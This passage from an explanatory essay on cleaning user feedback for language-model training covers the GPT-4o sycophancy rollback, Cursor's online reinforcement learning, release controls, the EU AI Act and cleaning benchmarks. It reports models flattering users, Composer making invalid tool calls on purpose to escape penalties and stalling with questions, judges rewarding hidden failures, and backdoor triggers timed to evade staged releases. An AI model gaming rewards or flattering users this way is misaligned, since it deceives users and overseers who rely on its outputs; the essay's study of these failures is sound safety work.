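In one item, the passage says newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradicts" and explained that the passage says 5 or 6 cents. In the second round, the same annotator rejected their own explanation, presumably because a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum. The label therefore counts as an error, although two of the other annotators accepted it. The method relies on annotators admitting their mistakes, so it would miss confident misreadings and false labels that trolls stand by.

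About 15% of the 878 labels turned out to be errors. Valid disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per item after the errors were gone. Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well various kinds of evidence could find the errors:

| Evidence used to rank the labels | Errors among the 100 most suspicious |
|---|---|
| None (random order) | 15 |
| A trained model's average confidence in the label | 24 |
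| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 42 |
| GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 46 |
| The other annotators' judgement of the explanations | 47 |

The model's confidence, a signal similar to those many label filters use, did only a little better than chance. About half of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious were valid answers to items with more than one valid answer, so a filter would have deleted disagreement it should keep. GPT-4 did nearly as well as the other annotators, but it had access to the explanations, and the trained model did not.

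A later attempt to replace the human explanations was less successful. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had language models write explanations for each possible label and then judge the explanations. The best version found 31 errors in its top 100.

Zuo and colleagues also trained small models on the data before and after removing the errors that annotators had admitted. Removal made the models' predictions less like the votes of 100 crowd workers, and one measure of the mismatch rose from 0.17 to 0.25. This doesn't prove that the removed labels were valid, because the crowd workers may have made the same mistakes.

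### One label per item

These methods need several ratings of the same item, while most feedback from a deployed chatbot consists of one user's reaction to one answer. Even four ratings are often too few. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair of answers, four random raters will all agree 25% of the time, making the pair look settled. Asking raters to explain their choices takes even more time. The VariErr annotators spent about 41 hours each on 500 items, or 20 minutes per item across all annotators. At that rate, 100,000 preference pairs would take nearly 33,000 hours.

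Even with one label per comparison, feedback contains some information about disagreement. If 1,000 users each compare a different short answer with a different long one, and 700 choose the short answer, a reward model can learn the 70% share from the whole set, but not why the other 300 chose differently. Perhaps 30% of people always want long answers, or perhaps everyone wants them for 30% of questions. A personal setting would help in the first case, and closer attention to the question would help in the second. Halpern and colleagues note that the same vote shares fit infinitely many mixtures of opinion, so collecting more anonymous votes on each pair wouldn't show which explanation is right. The developer would need to link several labels to each person, which would reduce privacy.

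It costs less to collect repeated ratings on only a sample of the pairs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing raters who reflect the diversity of the intended users and publishing each person's label instead of an average. A developer could train a model on this sample to predict which of the remaining pairs people would disagree about, and exempt contrary labels on those pairs from automatic deletion. So far, such predictions are weak. When comparing a pair that raters disagreed about with one they agreed on, the models that Zhang and colleagues trained ranked the wrong pair as more divisive at least 35% of the time.

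## The case for testing the updated model as well as its data

The methods described so far examine individual examples or the people who supplied them. But an update can do harm even when no single example in it is faulty. Some developers therefore argue that they must decide whether to release a new version based on how it behaves, however carefully they have cleaned its data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

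The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory from past conversations, fresher data, and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the combined version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

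OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 0.3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. The candid answer still leads by 0.18 after one change and by 0.06 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.06 and training begins to favour it.

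Before release, the model did well on offline evaluations, which use stored prompts instead of live users, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this. It had to weigh the good results against a few people's impressions, and it decided to release the model.

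The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Sincere votes and label filters

It's hard to name a label filter that would have caught the problem. Suppose users vote carefully and honestly, and give a thumbs-up to 90% of the agreeable answers they rate and 85% of the candid ones. A reviewer who read the votes one by one would find nothing to delete, but training would turn the five-point difference into a preference for agreeable answers.

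This difference is to be expected. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Cross-checking flags votes that differ from the general pattern, so here it would tend to flag the people who rewarded candour. Tracking each user's reliability wouldn't help either, because the voters were sincere and consistent. Nor would a robust loss, because it follows the majority.

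Influence functions come closest, since Min and colleagues used them with some success to find labels reversed to favour flattery. But a developer has to suspect sycophancy before collecting the trusted pairs that the method needs, and could then also write a test for it. The most plausible remedy on the data side was to give all the votes less weight, as Meta did when it made annotators' preferences the main reward for its characters. OpenAI would have had to measure the trained model's behaviour to know how much to reduce that weight.

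### What OpenAI changed, and what happened later

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it would change its release process by adding sycophancy tests, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a version early. It also said that problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

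There is some evidence that flattery has decreased. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, OpenAI claims, based on its own measurements, that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model, cut sycophantic replies by more than two thirds.

Tests missed a later fault in a different way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI measured the rise only because a safety researcher had noticed a few such words and asked colleagues to include them in a check on verbal habits. The numbers did not look alarming at the time.

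The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal for that personality tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to ordinary answers, which OpenAI attributes partly to a feedback loop in which examples written by the model went back into its training data.

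No single mention of a goblin was an error. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered training examples that contained the creature words only after comparing the behaviour of successive versions of the model. The filter needed care because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The repair came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already started, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

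The most recent case tests OpenAI's promise about blocking releases. On 29 October 2026 the company updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT accounts, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher rates of factual error than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its scores on health questions fell too:

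| Test | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

OpenAI released the update anyway. Its error rates were still lower than those of the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and some of the drops in the table are small. But OpenAI's release note gave no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can see some of what the update made worse but not how much it reduced flattery. Developers can use testing to learn what a release will make worse, but someone still has to decide how much decline is acceptable.

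### Cursor's five-hour cycle

At Cursor the decision comes up several times a day. Its first system of this kind served Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

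0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

Cursor releases updated models quickly because its training method uses the results of the current model's own actions to estimate which actions to encourage. After an update, the old results come from a model no longer in use, so Cursor has to release the new one to collect fresh data. For Tab, releasing the model and collecting the data took between one and a half and two hours.

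In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, the model that writes and edits code. The company turns billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from user interactions into rewards, uses them to update the model, and runs the result through tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant regression. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two figures are weak evidence of general improvement because they measure much the same signals that training rewarded. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

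### A removal rule that backfired

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. The model then learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never give it a negative reward. The filter had this effect even though it looks like ordinary data cleaning, since an invalid call is weak evidence of the code's quality.

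The simplified Tab reward shows why, though Cursor has not published the one it used for Composer. A discarded example has no effect on training, which is much like a reward of zero:

| Chance of success | Expected reward for a real attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60% | +0.35 | 0 | −0.25 |

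On hard tasks, training makes real attempts less likely because they usually fail. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so some other action must become more likely, and broken calls carry no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the table, a real attempt is then the better choice whenever it has any chance of success.

Cursor's experience shows that a model can learn to exploit a removal rule during training without any attacker. The same could happen with other filters if the model's behaviour affects what they remove. For example, if a developer discards conversations in which the user gives no clear verdict, the model could avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by giving an evasive one that leaves the user unsure. A developer can watch for this by tracking the share of examples each filter removes. A rise from one version to the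 next may mean that the model has learned to trigger the filter.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Each question might have been sensible on its own. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, then changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because users who need working code will notice it. That is plausible for programming, where code either runs or fails, but much less so for personal advice. The Tom's Guide article *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a study in *Science* in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. Users like these wouldn't report flattery as a fault, and their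 approval would count as a success in an A/B test.

### Controls for each update

The troubles at OpenAI and Cursor suggest a sequence of controls that doesn't depend on finding bad examples one at a time:

1. Store each new collection of feedback as a separate batch. Record when the developer collected it, which version wrote the answers, and what the filters removed.
2. Train two candidates from the same earlier version, one with the new batch and one without it, and keep all other settings the same.
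3. Run both candidates on a fixed set of trusted test prompts that never enters training.
4. Release the better candidate to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Set limits in advance for complaints, errors and other measures, and stop if the results cross one.
5. Keep the previous version ready to run, and return to it if a serious fault appears.
6. If a batch turns out to be bad later, go back to the last version trained without it and retrain on the batches that remain.

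The test set has to be large if the fault is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of bad answers from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about 3,800 prompts for each version. With a release every five hours, each test will produce a false alarm about once every four days, and a hundred tests will produce many every day. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms but miss more real faults.

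Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow drift. If each update raises the rate of bad answers by 0.1 percentage points, no single comparison is likely to reveal it, but after 50 updates the rate has risen by five points. At Cursor's pace, 50 updates would take about ten days. The developer should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older version. The developer should also add to the trusted set over time, because people start using the assistant for new things. OpenAI admitted that it had not given much attention to deeply personal advice, a use that had become far more common within a year.

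Training the model with and without a batch of feedback extends Reject On Negative Impact, the spam defence that tested one email at a time. A batch has a larger effect than a single example, so its effect is easier to distinguish from random differences between runs, though a small effect may need repeated comparisons. If the batch does harm, the developer can split it in half and test each half. Four rounds of halving narrow the search to a sixteenth of the batch, provided the harm comes from one part. When the harm is spread evenly, as with the thumbs-up votes, every half will look slightly bad and the developer has to reconsider the whole signal.

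The same comparison can reveal changes that are harmful only in combination. OpenAI had tested its changes separately before merging them. In the hypothetical example with three changes, adding any one to the old model leaves the candid answer ahead, so testing them separately reveals no problem. Removing any one from the combined model puts the candid answer ahead again, which shows that the combination is at fault. This requires one extra training run for each change, which takes modest compute for a small model but a great deal for the largest.

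A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault that the tests missed. It also reveals rare faults, but only if each stage is long enough. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 conversations and a 95% chance in a trial of 30,000. Somebody also has to recognise the fault when it appears. OpenAI extended its GPT-4o update from the first general users to all of them in about a day, and needed two more days to be sure that something was wrong. A staged release that has to fit within a five-hour retraining cycle is too short to reveal harms that take a week to appear.

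Going back to an earlier version repairs the model but not the data. While a faulty version is running, people's reactions to its answers enter the logs for the next update. For example, a developer might train version 12 on batch 12 and discover only after releasing version 15 that the batch was bad. Deleting the batch doesn't remove its effect on version 15's weights, so the developer has to return to version 11 and retrain on batches 13 to 15. But those batches contain reactions to answers from versions 12 to 14, so they may carry the fault too. Without a record of which version wrote each answer, the developer can't tell which examples to check. The goblins in GPT-5.5's training data had survived in much the same way.

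Such records require less personal information than a reliability score for each user, since the developer can remove a batch without knowing who contributed to it. But the developer must keep the feedback itself, along with old versions of the model and their settings. If the developer deletes conversations after a fixed period or at a user's request, exact retraining from an old version may no longer be possible.

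### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of this for certain systems, as set out in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. Paragraph 5 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The article does not prescribe a method, so developers could use filters, tests and rollback to help them comply.

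User ratings seem to fall under paragraph 4, because a model's answers affect the ratings it later learns from. It's less certain that strategic voting falls under paragraph 5. That paragraph concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but users who vote for false answers are using a voting button that the developer gave them.

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that Article 55 deals with general-purpose models. A general chatbot therefore doesn't come under Article 15 merely because it learns from its users.

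The article also does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

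Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It's unclear whether a routine update on new feedback would count as such a change. The amendment also treats products that meet certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This could satisfy the rule on poisoning, but the provision doesn't mention the rule on feedback loops.

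### Faults that tests miss

The main objection to relying on tests is that they detect only the behaviour they were designed to measure. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on simulated users' reactions and then gave them standard sycophancy tests. In one test, the model comments on an argument, a mathematical solution or a poem, and the prompt sometimes includes a remark such as "I really like the argument". Another language model then judges whether the remark made the comments more positive. Training on user feedback hardly changed the scores, even though the experiment studied the manipulation and deception that such training can produce. A developer who used only these tests would have seen little reason to delay a release.

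A sycophancy test may measure the wrong kind of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests that define it differently. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues counts how often it repeats the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology. ELEPHANT checks for answers that protect the user's self-image, for example by offering emotional validation or accepting a doubtful premise. The GPT-4o update's habit of endorsing doubts and anger is closest to what ELEPHANT measures, and a model could have that habit even if it never abandoned a correct answer in arithmetic.

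Supporters can reply that people sometimes notice what no test measures. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o, and its employees saw the goblins in GPT-5.5 immediately. This open-ended testing is slow and depends on who does it, so it suits a release every few months better than one every five hours. It also works only for behaviour that testers see. A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, and an attacker can wait until the last stage of the release to use it.

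## What cleaning changes after one update and after many

Developers can compare these approaches by cleaning the same data in several ways and training a model on each version. Yeh and Li did this for a single round of training in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. Other researchers have retrained models over many rounds, with each model producing the training examples for the next.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

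Yeh and Li used Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses to harmful prompts. After each cleaning, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO on the pairs. They used two measures to compare this new model with one trained the same way on the uncleaned data. The average reward is the mean score that a separate reward model gave the new model's answers. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the new model's answer at least as highly as the other model's.

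Ten of the 13 methods formed five matched pairs, in which one method removed the flagged examples and the other reversed their labels. The flags came from GPT-4o, from the average reward gap, from a majority or a unanimous vote of six reward models, or from a measure of how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response. The other three methods only removed data. For the first four detectors, the average rewards were:

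| Detector and treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, removed | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
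| Unanimous vote, reversed | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Of the 13 methods, only removal by majority vote raised the reward on all four datasets. Across the five matched pairs, removal gave a higher reward than reversal in 16 of 20 comparisons. Reversal beat the uncleaned data in only three of the 20, once by 0.005 points.

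### Why reversing labels did worse

Many of the flagged pairs that Yeh and Li read had poor prompts or correct labels, so reversing the labels can't improve them. Suppose a committee flags 100 pairs, of which 25 have reversed labels, 40 have correct labels and 35 contain two bad responses. Before cleaning, 60 of these pairs favour a bad response. Reversing all the labels corrects 25 but spoils 40, so 75 pairs then favour a bad response. Removing all 100 pairs leaves none that favour a bad response, but also discards the 40 correct labels.

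The same reasoning suggests that reversal should do better when the detector is more precise, and there is some evidence of this. With the stricter unanimous vote, reversal beat removal on Anthropic-HH and, narrowly, on HelpSteer2. Reversal after a majority vote also raised the reward on Anthropic-HH from 6.00 to 7.01, which suggests that this dataset contains many labels that were simply reversed, at least by the reward models' standards.

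The results on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to explain. Removing the pairs that all six reward models voted against lowered the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, about as far as reversing them did. But the majority vote removes those same pairs, plus those with four or five votes against them, and it raised the reward to 8.48. Poor prompts and correct labels can't easily account for both results. Two other scoring models also rated the 3.27 model far below the uncleaned one, so the problem is probably in the training, not the scoring. Removing only the unanimous cases may by chance have left a bad mix of pairs, or a training run may have gone wrong. Yeh and Li report no repeated training runs that would distinguish between these explanations.

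### Other models and training methods

Yeh and Li also tested removal by majority vote with four other models, ranging from Llama3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-7B. On Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the reward of all four models by 0.7 to 2.7 points. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the reward in only three of eight cases, and one of those gains was just 0.004. The first two datasets contain many attempts to draw out harmful answers, so they may have had more bad pairs to remove.

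The researchers also tried seven alternatives to DPO on Llama3-8B, and removal raised the reward in 26 of 28 cases. One alternative, robust DPO, uses a loss that corrects for an assumed flip rate, but cleaning still raised its reward from 4.24 to 5.39 on Anthropic-HH and from 4.90 to 6.04 on PKU-SafeRLHF, with smaller gains on the other two datasets. Robust DPO with cleaned data also scored lower than ordinary DPO with uncleaned data on all four datasets. This counts against keeping every example and relying on the loss, though a poorly chosen flip rate could have lowered robust DPO's scores.

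The two exceptions were KTO, which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, and CPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy. With KTO, removal lowered the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF from 3.83 to 3.37. With CPO, it lowered the reward on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31, but GPT-4o rated the new model's answers at least as highly on 70.5% of the prompts.

### What the scores measure

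A model can have a win-tie rate well above 50% without being better than the model it is compared with, because ties count for both. If two equally good models tie on 40% of the prompts and split the rest evenly, each has a win-tie rate of 70%. In the main experiment, the win-tie rate was above 50% in 45 of 52 cases, but the average reward fell in 24 of those 45.

The average reward has a different weakness, because reward models both chose the data and scored the result. If the committee and the scoring model all score long answers higher, removing the labels of people who prefer short ones will raise the average reward even though those labels were right. Yeh and Li partly addressed this by scoring the answers with two more reward models, which also gave higher scores to removal by majority vote in seven of eight cases. One of the two has the same design as a committee member, so this check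 is not fully independent. Yeh and Li also had people compare 50 pairs of answers from Anthropic-HH, and these people largely agreed with GPT-4o.

The researchers tested the reward-gap method at four removal rates and reported a favourable result. On Anthropic-HH, the four rates gave rewards of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. The average gain was 0.12, but choosing the best rate raised it to 0.33. On PKU-SafeRLHF, only one of the four rates beat the uncleaned data. The majority vote has no removal rate to choose, so its results don't have this selection problem.

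The experiments also didn't include a comparison with removing the same number of pairs at random. Some of the benefit of cleaning may come from better prompts or a smaller dataset, because one method improved the reward without using the labels. It kept only the 6,000 prompts that a tagging program rated most complex, discarding about 96% of Anthropic-HH, and the reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72. The majority vote did better than this method on all four datasets, so prompt selection probably doesn't explain all of the majority vote's gain.

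Yeh and Li acknowledge that they couldn't measure recall or the rate of false alarms without true labels. They also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. Their benchmark shows that filtering can produce a model that other AI systems rate more highly, but it can't show whether the filtering removed errors or minority viewpoints.

### Relabelling by degrees

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, argue that removal wastes information and that a gentler form of relabelling can recover it. Their method treats each label as partly correct, partly reversed and partly a tie. During DPO, it takes a pair's reward gap, subtracts the average gap of recent pairs and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a number z. The three weights are then proportional to:

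correct: p_c × e^(z/τ)

reversed: p_r × e^(−z/τ)

tie: p_t × e^(−|z|/τ′)

Here p_c, p_r and p_t are starting weights, and τ and τ′ set how quickly the weights respond to z. With hypothetical starting weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and both τ and τ′ equal to 1, a z of −2 puts 95% of the weight on the label being reversed, while a z of 0 puts 50% on a tie. Training mixes the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a third loss that pulls the gap towards zero. The third loss handles pairs in which neither answer deserves to win, which plain relabelling has no way to do. The method starts with ordinary DPO and corrects a pair strongly only when one of the three weights clearly leads.

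Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the best of eight alternatives won 55.5%. The alternatives included ROPO, which filters as it trains. The method's win rate varied, however. On test prompts from Anthropic-HH, it was 65% for a Qwen model with seven billion weights and 46% for one with 1.5 billion.

Because the method uses z, it can treat a label as almost certainly reversed when the model has no preference between the two responses. For example, if the average gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a pair with a gap of 0 has a z of −2. Cho and colleagues didn't compare their method with removal by an outside committee, so their results don't contradict those of Yeh and Li. The two studies suggest that relabelling works better when the method can also leave a pair undecided.

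### Nightly updates with different judges

A single round of training doesn't show what happens when a model learns from data that its own earlier versions helped to create. Sirisilp Kongsilp studied this in *Learning through Discernment*, using small language models that trained every night on their own work. In most experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It attempted 30 purchases a day, a simulated user reacted to each, and a judge decided which attempts the model should learn from. At night, the model trained on that day's lessons and on others from recent nights. An exam on 50 unseen requests gave a score from 0 to 100. There were 127 runs, some a year long.

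The judges were:

- The true outcome, which a deployed system normally can't see.
- The user's stated verdict, read by a rule that knew which kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen.
- The model itself, reviewing its own steps and purchase.
- The model itself, with the user's words added.
- A separate model that read the request and the user's reaction, and did not change during the run.

When the true outcome was used to judge, the average score rose from about 13 to 62 in a week and stayed there. Models that judged themselves improved almost as fast, reaching 55 if they didn't read the user's words and 45 if they did, but by day 14 their scores had fallen to 27 and 23. A developer who stopped after the first week would have concluded that self-judging worked. In the year-long runs, the self-judging model that read the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.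 None of the four designs for the part of the model that was learning prevented the decline.

The separate judge did well only when it distinguished approval from politeness. One version counted messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night, and failed attempts made up at least 96% of what those three models learned. The next version, which scored only clear verdicts, misclassified 1.0% of recorded polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks.

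### Wrong lessons and scarce lessons

Across 97 of the two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on the final exam. The rank correlation was −0.81, or −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp points out that part of this relationship is circular, because a model that has already collapsed can supply only failed attempts.

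The first night gives better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a separate judge, seven included a failed attempt in the first night's lessons. Six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less, compared with none of the other 13. These models learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so one mistake had far more influence than it would among millions of examples.

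In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems and varied how many of the solutions were correct. When all of them were correct, the share of new problems that the model solved rose by 7.4 percentage points. The gain shrank roughly in proportion to the share of correct solutions, to 5.4 points when three quarters were correct, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were.

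By contrast, discarding three quarters of the correct solutions for each problem hardly changed the result, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. This supports a strict filter when data is plentiful. But the tests could determine whether a program was correct, and one correct program may teach much the same as another. Discarding feedback from three quarters of the people who prefer short answers would change what the model learns about preferences. Zhou and colleagues also found that wrongly rejecting solutions did more harm in a form of reinforcement learning that pushed the model away from rejected solutions.

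Clean lessons were not always enough for Kongsilp's models either. The four successful runs with the improved judge had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was used as the judge. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but some earlier runs kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

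In another experiment, the models handled customer service for an airline and a shop. The simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the work had been done. The separate judge read the customers' thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from 23% to 4% on exams that also covered telephone support, which it never practised.

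Training on the true outcome also lowered the larger model's score, from 23% to 13%. All the lessons were correct, but about three quarters concerned the airline, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its telephone support score fell from 32% to 10%. A filter that accepts only successes can narrow the training data to what the model already does well. Each judge had only three runs, so the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

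The whole study is also limited because all the users were simulated, the models were tiny by commercial standards, and one author designed both the shop's users and the judges. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to finish a purchase. They bought something on 19% of exam tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks with the true outcome as judge, but the purchases matched the requests no better. A larger model with more varied skills might not lose them so quickly. The judges also differed in more than accuracy. With every judge except the true outcome, the shopping model got a second attempt after a failure, and the two attempts could be added as a preference pair.

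### How a judge's errors compound

A simple recursion shows how a model can improve at first and decline later under the same judge. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer: correct ones, obvious failures, and hidden failures that users like. The judge accepts 60% of the correct answers, 10% of the obvious failures and 90% of the hidden ones. If each new version reproduces the mix of answers that the judge accepted, then:

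next share of a kind = current share × acceptance rate / overall acceptance rate

Starting with 70% correct answers, 28% obvious failures and 2% hidden failures, the shares are:

| Updates | Correct | Obvious failures | Hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| 5 | 82% | under 0.1% | 18% |
| 10 | 38% | under 0.1% | 62% |

After two updates, cleaning looks successful because the total failure rate has fallen from 30% to 7%, but the ratio of hidden failures to correct answers is multiplied by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, with every update. The share of failures that the judge accepts also rises, from 15% for the first version to 90% for the tenth, even though the judge itself stays the same.

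Researchers have seen similar shifts in reinforcement learning, where a verifier (a program or model that checks answers) supplies the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that the share of wrong answers one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. The same verifier wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A filter like this would also remove good examples mainly from the hardest problems, where the model needs them most.

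A filter's low error rate at the start doesn't guarantee a good model. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested one verifier that accepted wrong numerical answers on both sides of the correct value and another that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first but led to worse models, probably because its errors all pushed in the same direction. Developers therefore have to measure a filter's errors again after each update, using the new version's answers.

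The recursion leaves out the possibility that learning to avoid obvious failures may also reduce hidden ones. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) includes this effect in a similar model with two kinds of error. Over eight rounds of self-training, accepted mistakes offset some, but not all, of the benefit. Compounding can also help the developer. Zhou and colleagues had a model write small video games and trained it on those that launched without errors. On unfamiliar types of game, the share that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2% in three rounds. When they used a filter that accepted mostly broken games, the first round brought no improvement.

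Zhou and colleagues began each round from the original model and kept 111 games known to work in the training data. Both choices may have helped, since Kongsilp's models carried their previous training forward and had no such fixed set. In the recursion, trusted correct answers slow the growth of hidden failures. If trusted answers make up a share m of each training set, a small share of hidden failures is multiplied by about 1.5 × (1 − m) at each update, so it shrinks only if m is more than one third. Collecting that many trusted answers would be expensive for a developer with millions of user reactions, though fewer would be needed if the judge favoured hidden failures less strongly.

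A biased committee can also have different effects in the short and long term. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated retraining on filtered data in linear regression. With enough data, the estimates converge on the knowledge encoded in the verifier. They improve steadily if the verifier is unbiased, but eventually get worse if it is strongly biased. The six reward models that improved Llama3-8B in one round might therefore pull a model towards the responses they score highly over many rounds. Fresh feedback from users would counteract this, unless the committee kept removing it.

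### An experiment that could settle the dispute

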